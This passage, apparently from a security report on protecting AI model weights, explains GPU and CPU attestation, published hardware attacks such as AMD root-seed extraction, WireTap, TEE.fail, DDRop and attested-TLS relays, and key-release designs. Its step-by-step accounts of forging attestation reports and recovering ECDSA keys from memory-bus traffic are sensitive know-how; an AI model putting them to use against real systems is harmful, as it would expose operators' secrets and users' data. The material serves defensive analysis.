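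Next, the verifier requests the report, which has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these to download two reference integrity manifests, files in which NVIDIA lists the permitted hashes. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks before comparing the hashes one by one. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU into its "ready" state and start work.

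A GPU that passes this check is running firmware NVIDIA has approved. The firmware may still have flaws, and outsiders can't easily check for them because most of it is closed-source. AMD and Intel customers can at least compute the expected hash of their own VM image, but GPU customers have to take the reference values from NVIDIA.

### Why a customer needs both reports

If the owner of the 140 GB model checks only the GPU's report, the weights may pass through an ordinary virtual machine (VM) on their way to a protected GPU, and the hypervisor can read them in that VM. If the owner checks only the processor's report, a sound confidential VM may send the weights to a GPU with its protection turned off, or to a device that imitates a GPU.

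The two reports also have to come from the same machine. An H100's report identifies the GPU but not the processor it is attached to. Software inside the confidential VM links the two by checking the GPU's report and setting up encryption keys with that GPU. The owner can trust the software to do this because the processor's report includes a measurement of it. If an attacker forges the processor's report, the owner can no longer rely on the link to the GPU either.

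### Recovering AMD's root seed

The hash chain protects new firmware from flaws in old firmware only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from an EPYC 7413, a Milan chip, using software alone. They needed control of the host, including the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. An administrator can replace that firmware remotely through the management controller.

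The attack began with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Milan chips accept encrypted firmware, but AMD's signature covers the encrypted form rather than the decrypted code that runs. Someone who interferes with the decryption key can therefore change the code without invalidating the signature. AMD couldn't correct the permanent code, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number of the corrected firmware. An attacker could still load the old firmware and take it over, but would get only the signing key for the lowest version.

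The researchers then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the seed against reading but not against writing. This gave them two ways to get the seed. They could make the chip trust firmware signed with their own key and label it version 255, for which the formula applies no hashes. Or they could try to set the seed's bits to 1, one at a time. If the signing key changed, the bit had been 0, and if it didn't, the bit had already been 1.

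An attacker who has the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. The attacker no longer needs the chip and can forge reports on another computer. AMD can't replace a seed fused into a chip, so a customer who wants to be safe has to reject Milan reports or trust the operator for other reasons.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This reply is weak because AMD's remedy for that flaw was to make stolen keys useless for newer versions, and the seed extraction defeats that remedy. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first stage of the attack, but they have had other attestation failures, including the forged reports in the Mior attack on Zen 5.

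### Reading a signing key off the memory bus

An attacker can also steal signing keys by placing an interposer in a memory socket, which exposes the encrypted traffic to and from the memory module. Neither AMD's nor Intel's memory encryption has a random element, so an observer who knows which values a program might write to an address can record the ciphertext of each one and later identify those values without decrypting them.

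A ciphertext dictionary works unusually well against signing software. To make a signature with the common ECDSA method, a program picks a secret one-time number k and multiplies a point on a curve by k. To save time, it first computes a table of multiples of the point, then processes k a few bits at a time, selecting one entry for each group. If it processes 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k requires 64 selections. Careful programs prevent timing attacks from revealing which entry was selected, but they still write the selected value to memory, where its ciphertext matches one of 16 dictionary entries. Each match reveals 4 bits, so matching all 64 selections reveals the whole of k.

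The permanent private key d then follows from ordinary arithmetic. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and with z as the hash of the signed message,

d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

where n is a public constant of the curve. One observed signature is therefore enough.

In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that used this weakness to extract Intel's attestation keys from SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The researchers said the keys let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected (The Hacker News, 2025). According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers demonstrated it against four blockchain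 networks that relied on SGX to keep secrets from their own members.

Four weeks later, much of the same team published *TEE.fail*, an attack on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors.

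The attacker in these tests also controls the host's software. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to enable TDX, but the interposer could watch only one channel, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the data they wanted to observe on that channel. They also forced the processor to send data to memory instead of keeping it in the cache, and paused the protected program at chosen moments. These steps are difficult, but confidential computing already assumes that a hostile host can take them.

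The researchers took a machine with the status "UpToDate" and extracted the key that Intel certifies for each processor. They could then approve their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The Ritual developer's post describes a forged report that passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

On AMD's Zen 5, the team recovered signing keys from a confidential VM that was running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ciphertext hiding was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext through the processor. It doesn't stop an attacker from reading ciphertext off the wires outside the chip.

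A stolen Intel key works on any computer, so an attacker could buy one server, extract its key at home, and use it to impersonate a protected machine anywhere. Guards at the customer's data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker extracts the key elsewhere. A customer who accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor is therefore trusting every owner of such a processor not to extract its key.

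### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also used their forged Intel reports to get past NVIDIA's attestation without compromising the GPU. They tested dstack, a Phala Network toolkit that runs packaged applications inside TDX machines and can combine them with NVIDIA's GPU-CC.

The researchers ran the workload without any protection. They forged a TDX report for the processor. For the GPU, they obtained a report from a protected GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. That report was authentic and would have passed all of NVIDIA's certificate, revocation and measurement checks. They did this with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model. A user of the language model would have seen apparently valid evidence for both chips while the operator could read every prompt.

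NVIDIA could make this harder by having the GPU sign a statement about the processor it is connected to. But the GPU would need a reliable way to identify that processor, and an attacker with a stolen processor key could again give a false identity. Checking that both chips belong to a known server is a more practical defence for now.

### Making the processor use old or misplaced data

An attacker can also forge a proof without stealing the signing key, by changing what the key signs. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, but other interposers interfere with it, so that the processor works with the wrong data and puts a false measurement in a validly signed report.

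BadRAM (2024) was a simple forerunner. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer. By changing this information, an attacker can make two addresses lead to the same place in memory and reach protected data through an unprotected address. De Meulemeester's conference slides, *BadRAM* (2025), put the total cost at about $10 and report a complete break of SEV-SNP attestation. Intel and AMD now check for duplicate addresses at start-up.

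Battering RAM (2025) uses an interposer, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, that behaves normally while the server starts and redirects addresses only after that check is over. According to the researchers' website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), flipping a switch starts the redirection. Keysight (2025), a maker of test instruments, reports that the team could read and write any SGX memory unencrypted and falsify the attestation of SEV-SNP machines. KU Leuven puts the cost at under 50 euros. The attack works only on DDR4 memory, because DDR5 sends addresses in a different format that makes the redirection impractical.

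DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, brought active attacks to DDR5. It drops writes instead of redirecting them. The interposer causes an error in the write command so that the memory module discards it, then blocks the error signal to the processor. The processor later accepts the old data because the encryption has no freshness check. De Meulemeester and colleagues list parts costing $159. Their board runs at full memory speed, whereas TEE.fail's interposer had to slow the memory down, which a watchful operator might notice. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do everything else in software.

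On Intel TDX, the team attacked the TDX module as it creates a new page table for a VM. The module fills the table with empty entries, but DDRop drops those writes, so data the attacker left there earlier stays in place. The attacker's own VM then treats this data as its page table and can reach any address in the server's memory. The researchers report that this step works every time, and they used it in two ways.

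In the first demonstration, the researchers switched another customer's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. They couldn't set the debug flag directly because it is encrypted under the victim's key. Instead, they overwrote the ciphertext so that it decrypted to random bits, with a 50% chance of turning the flag on. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs two on average and has about a 97% chance of succeeding within five (1 − 0.5⁵). The hypervisor then copied the victim's memory, and the researchers restored the original ciphertext. The victim kept running, and its attestation looked the same as before. The attack works only in TDX's default integrity mode.

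The second demonstration also works in the stronger mode. The attacker starts a malicious VM and replaces its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The stronger mode doesn't detect this because it only detects data written under a different VM's key, and the attacker is altering a record of their own VM. The TDX module then issues a properly signed report that describes the trusted image. If the owner of the 140 GB model has configured a key service to release the key to that image, the malicious VM receives it.

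The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system rather than only read data from one. DDRop is also worse than key theft in one respect, because Intel can revoke a stolen key if it learns of the theft, but DDRop's forged report comes from a processor whose key nobody has stolen.

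### What a correct measurement leaves out

A report can also mislead a verifier even when every entry in it is accurate. The host gives each new VM ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs. The guest's kernel runs these programs with access to all of the guest's memory. The BadAML attack (2025) showed that a malicious host can put its own code in these programs. AMD's launch measurement doesn't cover the tables, so the report still matches the customer's reference values.

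Intel's standard guest firmware measures the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but the customer still needs to know what the right tables look like. The Ritual developer complains in their post that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for the tables, and that Google signs its guest firmware but does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm that Google released the firmware, but can't confirm what it does without reverse-engineering it. BadAML doesn't need physical access, and preventing the attack requires only software and published reference values.

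### The right report on the wrong connection

Even an accurate report from a genuine machine doesn't protect a customer's data if the data goes to a different machine. Most internet connections use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. In its opening handshake, the two ends agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds a hardware report, so the client can check the machine and set up encryption in one step.

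Some versions, such as Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard called TLS-a, send the hardware report in place of the ordinary certificate (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*). The report shows that the client has reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another server that passes the same check, such as one in the attacker's laboratory. Keeping an ordinary certificate alongside the report prevents this.

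Attackers can also use a genuine report in a relay attack. Suppose a client wants to reach confidential VM S, and an attacker has stolen the temporary private key that S uses in its handshakes. The attacker answers the client, forwards the client's challenge to S, and returns the report from S in its own handshake. The report is authentic and fresh, and the stolen key makes the handshake signature valid. But the client has agreed on encryption keys with the attacker, who can read everything the client sends.

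Designers had tried to prevent this by putting a value from the handshake into the report. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven choices with ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, and all seven failed. They were the client's TLS random number, a separate random number for attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. The paper argues that the report must include a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

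One affected vendor was told of the flaw in October 2025. It was assigned CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026 and got wider press coverage in July. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes it in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads, on both AMD and Intel hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Sardar and colleagues still listed both as vulnerable in September 2026.

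The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. The researchers compare this with lower scores for BadRAM and Fabricked and with TEE.fail, which has none, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, since TEE.fail lacks a score only because the chip makers declined to treat it as a vulnerability. The relay attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must first extract the temporary key from the confidential VM's memory or predict it. The attacker may be able to predict it if the VM generates keys from poor random numbers, and AMD disclosed in 2025 that some Zen 5 chips could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. An attacker who has broken into S completely has little need for a relay, so the attack matters most when only the key leaks, which is enough to expose whole conversations.

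This failure has the simplest remedy of those described here. The two ends finish the handshake, then compute a value from the connection's secrets, and the VM puts that value in its report. A relayed report contains the value for the connection between S and the attacker, which differs from the value the client computes. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the TLS standards group, adds that long-running services need to repeat attestation after the handshake anyway, so attesting during the handshake gains little. Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake in September 2026.

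The switch may be awkward for existing applications because the attestation step has to be integrated into their TLS software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties the report to the current connection without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. Its developers tested it on confidential VMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon.

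### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access, and that it published this limitation in 2021. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, a standard public vulnerability identifier, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position for DDR5 systems. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

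De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. They say that technicians and contractors working inside data centres could install an interposer, as could someone in the supply chain before the server arrives, or a government that compels the operator to give it access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that physical access is the threat such hardware is meant to withstand.

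Data-centre security reduces this risk. The Ritual developer's post, although critical of the chip makers, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites, and points out that an interposer attack leaves physical traces and potential witnesses. It describes secret legal orders as more worrying, and notes that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each with a ban on telling the customer. That number is weak evidence of a threat to running machines, because the letters can be used only to obtain certain records, such as subscriber details, and do not authorise anyone to tamper with a server.

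The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google until 2025. Glaze considers it a mistake to promise that the host is no longer trusted at all, and sees the technology's purpose as making it too expensive to force disclosure of customer data. By this standard, the attacks matter because they lower that cost. Needing a $159 device that takes minutes to install would do little to deter a state that wants a leading model's weights.

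Intel and AMD have described the limits of their encryption accurately, and those limits matter little to a bank that mainly fears remote intruders or careless administrators. Excluding physical attacks is harder to defend for attestation. Chuang and colleagues observe that many services accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. The report identifies the hardware and software that are running, but not who has physical control of the machine. If the protection depends on a secure building, customers need evidence about the building, which the standard report doesn't include.

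### Which fixes need new hardware

| Failure | Available without new hardware | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AMD root seed (Milan) | reject reports from Milan chips | write protection for the fuses |
| Stolen signing keys (WireTap, TEE.fail) | accept only known processors in known places | encryption that does not repeat ciphertext |
| Redirected addresses (Battering RAM) | Intel's stronger integrity mode, on chips that have it | integrity and freshness checks |
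| Dropped writes (DDRop) | the same mode, which protects the victim from debugging but does not stop forged measurements | freshness checks |
| Unmeasured tables (BadAML) | measure the tables and publish reference values | nothing |
| Relayed reports (attested TLS) | attest after the handshake | nothing |

To counter the stolen Intel keys, Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers accept proofs only from a list of processors they know to be in a secure place. Several blockchain projects have begun to do this. A key taken from an unlisted server then becomes useless, although a key stolen from a listed processor would still work.

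Intel is preparing a more general version called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each Intel report contains an identifier for the machine, and the operator would sign a statement that it controls the machine with that identifier. Resetting the machine's attestation identity would create a new identifier and invalidate old statements, so an operator could recover after a suspected key theft. According to the Ritual developer's post, Intel had published the specification but not yet released the tools. Google had no signed statement of this kind for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Microsoft's Azure had one, but its hardware report measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, which makes the customer's own software harder to verify. An ownership statement protects customers from strangers who pose as their cloud company, but not from the cloud company itself.

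Only better memory protection would do that, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. The older SGX on personal computers had integrity and replay protection. Intel dropped both when it moved SGX to servers, so that it could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Replay protection takes a lot of work at that scale because the processor has to track the latest version of every block and check it at each read. According to De Meulemeester's slides on BadRAM, Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned this stronger cryptography.

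The slides mention the alternative of building memory into the processor's package, where an interposer cannot reach it. This limits how much memory a server can have and prevents the owner from replacing it, so it doesn't suit general-purpose servers. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have their memory in the package. Gu and colleagues judge that probing it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The weights are therefore better protected from a memory interposer in the GPU's memory than in the processor's.

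## Releasing keys and credentials only to a verified machine

In the 140 GB example, the KMS gave the weights' key to any program with a valid access credential, and an ordinary host can read both the credential and the key. With attestation, the KMS can also require a report that describes the right software in a genuine TEE, then send the key in a form that only that TEE can open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for this exchange in their June 2025 paper.

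### Two keys and a sealed reply

The design uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first key. The model's owner generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it. The key management service (KMS) then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a key-encryption key that never leaves the KMS. The owner stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and deletes the unencrypted data key. The KMS therefore processes only 32 bytes, however large the model is.

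The following happens when a server starts:

1. A loader program on the host starts the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
2. The TEE generates a one-time pair of keys, a public key that encrypts and a private key that decrypts. The public key goes into the attestation report.
3. The TEE opens a TLS connection to the KMS through the host's network and sends the report and the wrapped key.
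4. The KMS checks the report's signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and returns it.
5. The TEE decrypts the reply with its private key, then decrypts the weights in its own memory.

The host carries all these messages but can't read the data key from any of them. If it puts its own public key in the report, the hardware's signature no longer matches. If it replays an old report, the KMS encrypts the reply for a TEE that no longer exists. A relay attack like those on attested TLS also fails, because only the TEE's private key can decrypt the reply the attacker receives.

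The TEE also needs to check that it is talking to the real KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that interception of this link could be devastating, for example if the TEE's TLS software doesn't validate certificates properly. An impostor could return its own key while the host supplied other weights encrypted under that key. The TEE would then serve the attacker's model to users, although the impostor still could not unwrap the real data key.

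Pattern Labs and Anthropic see an advantage in making decryption of the weights depend on permission from the KMS rather than on knowing a key. This holds only until the KMS releases the data key to the TEE. Anyone who then extracts the key from the TEE can decrypt every copy of that file without further permission from the KMS.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has built most of this exchange into its key management service (KMS). AWS first supported it for Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that a customer creates alongside a rented virtual machine. The customer writes the expected measurements into the key's policy, and AWS allows operations with the key only if the measurements in the enclave's signed report match. In September 2025, AWS extended the check to whole virtual machines (AWS, 2025). Until then, customers could configure a machine to lock out their own administrators but could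 not verify that a given machine had that configuration.

### The other secrets a server holds

A server that runs a model usually needs several more credentials: a token for fetching files from storage, a private key for its TLS certificate, and perhaps API keys for databases or outside services. The owner can't safely build them into the TEE's image, because the image is normally unencrypted and anyone who has it can extract them. Putting them in a configuration file supplied by the host would also expose them.

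The KMS can instead release these credentials the same way it releases the data key. If a request carries a valid attestation report, AWS can return decrypted data, a newly generated private key or random bytes, all encrypted with the public key from the report. The random bytes are useful because a TEE cannot trust random numbers from the host.

| Secret | What the host can do if it gets the secret first |
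|---|---|
| Data key | decrypt any copy of the weights it can obtain |
| Storage token | copy the encrypted files, and read or change whatever else the token opens |
| TLS private key | pose as the service and read the prompts that users send to it |
| API key | use the outside service in the workload's name |
| KMS login | nothing by itself, if the policy also requires attestation |

If a token, certificate or login is stolen, the owner can cancel it and limit the damage to the time before the cancellation, but nobody can cancel a data key for a file that the thief has already copied.

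A policy also has to distinguish between programs that share a TEE. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Kubernetes, software that starts and manages applications across many machines. The company runs each Kubernetes machine as a confidential VM. The attestation report covers what the VM contained at launch, but Kubernetes starts the applications later, so two applications on one machine have the same report. If the key service checked only the launch measurements, any application on the machine could get another's secrets.

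In ordinary Kubernetes, the central management software assigns each application an identity. That software runs outside the TEE, so a hostile operator could give a malicious application the model server's identity. Confidential AI therefore adds its own proof of which application is requesting the key. An application that runs a different image, or the right image with different start-up options, can fetch the encrypted weights but doesn't get the key.

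### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud provider's own KMS the most convenient choice because it may already support attestation. In their example of its weakness, an attacker takes over an administrator's account at a model owner that uses AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which KMS key protects them, and edits that key's policy to grant themselves access. The attacker then uses the KMS to decrypt the weights, without having to break the TEE or forge an attestation report.

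The attacker may not have to edit the key policy. If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS applies a default that gives the customer's account full access to the key, including decryption. AWS recommends narrower permissions, but these only help if an attacker can't easily take over an account that is allowed to widen them.

One remedy is to divide the power to change policies. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave* documents a small project that keeps a master key in an enclave. It recommends protecting that key with several KMS keys in separate AWS accounts, each run by different people. The scheme uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing. With five shares and a threshold of three, an attacker would need to take over three accounts, and the owner could lose two without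 losing the master key.

This arrangement doesn't protect the owner from AWS, which runs all the accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider has both physical and network access to its KMS and could bypass the policies. Nitro's reports also come from AWS's own hypervisor, so one company runs the machine, vouches for its state and holds the key. AWS says it designed Nitro to give its operators no access, and the security firm NCC Group examined its claims in 2023. This is useful evidence, but the customer still has to trust AWS.

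The owner can instead run a KMS on its own machine, which prevents an attacker in the cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this eliminates the risk of policy edits, but an attacker who takes over the owner's KMS machine can still change the policy or take the keys. The owner also has to build a secure KMS and secure its connection to the cloud. A single mistake in the KMS's software for checking reports could let a malicious image pass.

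The last option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, as RAND's top two levels effectively require. An administrator then has no outside key policy to edit, and an attacker has to break the TEE or its software. In a TEE without permanent storage, the KMS must keep the key in encrypted memory and run without interruption, because a shutdown would destroy the key. The owner could keep an unencrypted backup of the weights in case this happens, but a thief could steal it.

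| Attacker | Provider's KMS | Owner's KMS | KMS in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the owner's cloud administrator | **gets the key** | blocked | blocked |
| Controls the cloud provider | **gets the key** | blocked, unless it breaks the TEE | blocked, unless it breaks the TEE |
| Takes over the owner's own servers | blocked, unless they hold cloud logins | **gets the key** | blocked |
| Can forge attestation reports | **gets the key** | **gets the key** | **gets the key**, if the KMS serves other machines |

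Of the three options, a KMS inside the TEE protects best against people but depends most on the hardware. That is probably a good tradeoff for an owner who mainly fears stolen passwords, but it is a worse one for an owner who fears a state with physical access to the servers.

Wherever the KMS is, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of it to decrypt weights. A log may reveal a theft but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker needs only one reply from the KMS to steal the data key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This suits a service that loads a model once and runs for weeks, but one that starts and stops servers all day would need the KMS online most of the time.

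### Encrypting 140 GB

The usual cipher for such files is AES-GCM, which both encrypts data and detects changes to it. It works on blocks of 16 bytes and encrypts block number i as

C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(N, i + 1)

P_i is the original block, C_i is the encrypted block, and E_K is AES encryption with the data key. N is the nonce, a 12-byte number that must be different for each encryption under the same key. The counter i + 1 gives each block a different mask.

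The counter has 32 bits, so it can take 2³² values. Value 1 is reserved for the tag, a 16-byte check value that reveals tampering, and value 0 is never used. The limit for one nonce is therefore

(2³² − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes

or about 68.7 GB, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. This is the limit in the US standard for GCM, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007). The corresponding internet standard gave a figure one byte too high, as Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, pointed out. Two pieces can hold at most 137.4 GB, so the 140 GB model needs at least three, each with its own nonce. If a faulty program kept going past the limit, the counter would wrap around and the masks would repeat.

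In practice, pieces should be much smaller than the 68.7 GB maximum, because the TEE has to hold each piece as unchecked data until it has processed all of it and checked the tag. Each tag protects only its own piece, so it must also cover a piece number and the model version. Otherwise, a hostile host could reorder pieces or mix in some from an older version.

Reusing a nonce is a serious mistake. If a program encrypts two files under the same key and nonce, the masks are identical and cancel out:

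C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

If a company encrypts two versions of a model with the same key and nonce and later publishes the older one, anyone who kept both encrypted files can calculate the newer version without the key. Reusing a nonce can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which lets an attacker alter a file undetected.

Nonces chosen at random are very unlikely to repeat. If the model is split into 1 MB pieces, it needs 140,000 nonces, and the chance that any two match is below one in 10¹⁸. Repeats are more likely if a program counts nonces upwards but restarts from zero for each new version. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) has specified a variant, AES-GCM-SIV, that derives separate keys for each nonce and limits the harm if a nonce repeats.

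There is also a limit on how much data one key should encrypt in total. The forum question *AEAD encryption limitations* cites a limit of 350 GB for AES-GCM from the documentation of libsodium, a popular encryption library. That is only two and a half copies of this model, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic are right to warn that weights can exceed limits that rarely matter for other data. However, the limit is cautious, and a company that slightly exceeds it has not exposed its model. An observer's advantage in telling n encrypted blocks from random data is roughly n²/2¹²⁹, or around one in 10¹⁸ for 350 GB (about 22 billion blocks).

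Using a new data key for each version makes it easy to stay under the limit. AWS KMS goes further and derives a new key for every encryption.

Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, takes far less work for the key-encryption key than for the data key. To replace the key-encryption key, the KMS unwraps the 32-byte data key and wraps it again under the new key, leaving the weights file unchanged. To replace the data key, the owner has to encrypt all 140 GB of weights again. If a data key has leaked, only replacing the data key helps, and it protects only copies that the thief has not yet taken.

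### Which code gets the key

The KMS releases the key to any software whose measurement is on its list, even if that software can leak data, for example through a function that exports weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the program in the TEE to do nothing with weights or prompts beyond what inference requires. They suggest a generic program that can load many different models, so that the owner rarely needs to change it and have it audited again.

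The model owner, the service provider and the users who send prompts all have a reason to inspect this program. If the owner and the provider share the source code with each other, both can check that it doesn't leak their secrets, but users still can't. Publishing the code lets users check too.

The measurement is a hash of the finished image, so reading the source code doesn't reveal whether the builder added something to the image. Reproducible builds solve this by letting one party build and publish the image while the others rebuild it from the same source and compare the results. If every byte matches, the published image came from the code they read. Every step, from compiling the program to packaging the final image, must produce the same output each time, so details such as timestamps must not differ between builds. Where that isn't possible, analysts can use special tools to compare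 the finished program with the source code, or the parties can rely on an image that a trusted outside group has built and checked.

Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. According to a 2016 conference talk cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware into them.

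The image also contains other people's software. A flaw in the operating system's kernel or in PyTorch, a common library for running neural networks, can expose the weights just as a flaw in the owner's code can. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also advise restricting which outside services the TEE can contact.

In AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the reference hash covers everything in the virtual machine's image, so any lasting change to the software makes attestation fail after the next restart. The owner can't patch the machine in place and has to build a new image and approve its hash. Because the measurements describe the state at start-up, an intruder who breaks in later and changes only the running software can still pass the check.

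Debug mode lets the host inspect a TEE, so no TEE in debug mode should receive a key. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* states that enclaves in debug mode produce reports with only zeros in place of measurements, and that these reports cannot be used for attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a system can decrypt weights in a debug-mode TEE, it can probably decrypt them outside a TEE too.

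### Old software and old ciphertext

Suppose version 1 of the program has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE. The owner fixes it in version 2 and adds the new measurement to the KMS policy, but forgets to remove the old one. An attacker who controls the host can then start version 1, pass attestation with an accurate report, receive the data key and use the flaw to steal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The owner can prevent it by promptly deleting the old measurement from every policy that lists it.

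Some convenient policies make this mistake more likely. An AWS customer can approve every image signed with a particular certificate, to avoid changing the policy with each update. But old images signed with that certificate also remain approved. AWS's launch tool won't launch images whose certificate has expired, and the certificate in its instructions lasts 20 days. Short-lived certificates should therefore limit the exposure, although naming exact measurements is safer.

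A thief can also take the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The KMS may be compromised one day, or someone may find a weakness in the cipher. Quantum computers particularly threaten the reply in step 4, because they could break the public-key methods in common use today. Known quantum algorithms would weaken AES with a 32-byte key far less. The host carries the reply, so it can save a copy with the weights file and later use a quantum computer to recover the data key from the reply instead of attacking AES. Post-quantum encryption for both the TLS connection and the reply would prevent this attack.

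A stolen model can also lose value while the thief waits to read it, because newer models may overtake it. Prompts can stay sensitive for longer, for example if they contain medical details.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

A model owner who runs its own service can write its own release policy. Setting the policy is harder when a customer insists on running the model on the customer's machines, because the two companies have to agree on what those machines must prove. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposed shipping the weights as an encrypted container image, the format companies already use to distribute cloud software, and releasing the key only after attestation.

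In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a standard format for these conditions, called the Weight Custody Manifest. The release consisted of a preview specification, a Python toolkit and 91 tests, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. It is signed by both the model's builder and the custodian, the party that operates the key service. It can also link to a signature in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced to let users confirm that a model is authentic and unaltered.

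The release works much like the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, with a single-use challenge to guarantee a fresh report and, if the policy requires it, a GPU report. The key service must hold its own record of which manifest is valid. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with their request.

Permission also expires unless the TEE renews it at set intervals. If it expires, the TEE must stop serving and wipe the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that whoever deploys the system must connect this rule to the serving software and a suitable clock. A hostile host that controls the clock could delay the expiry. The software would also have to clear the decrypted weights from memory, since wiping the key doesn't remove them.

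The manifest doesn't determine where the key management service (KMS) should run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that if anyone except the model owner controls the KMS and is restrained only by software policies, they can decrypt the weights once they have the encrypted file. A custodian running the KMS on an ordinary server would be able to do this, whatever the manifest contains.

OPAQUE's public demonstration tests only the decision logic. It runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. All 91 tests passed, but they use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU reports.

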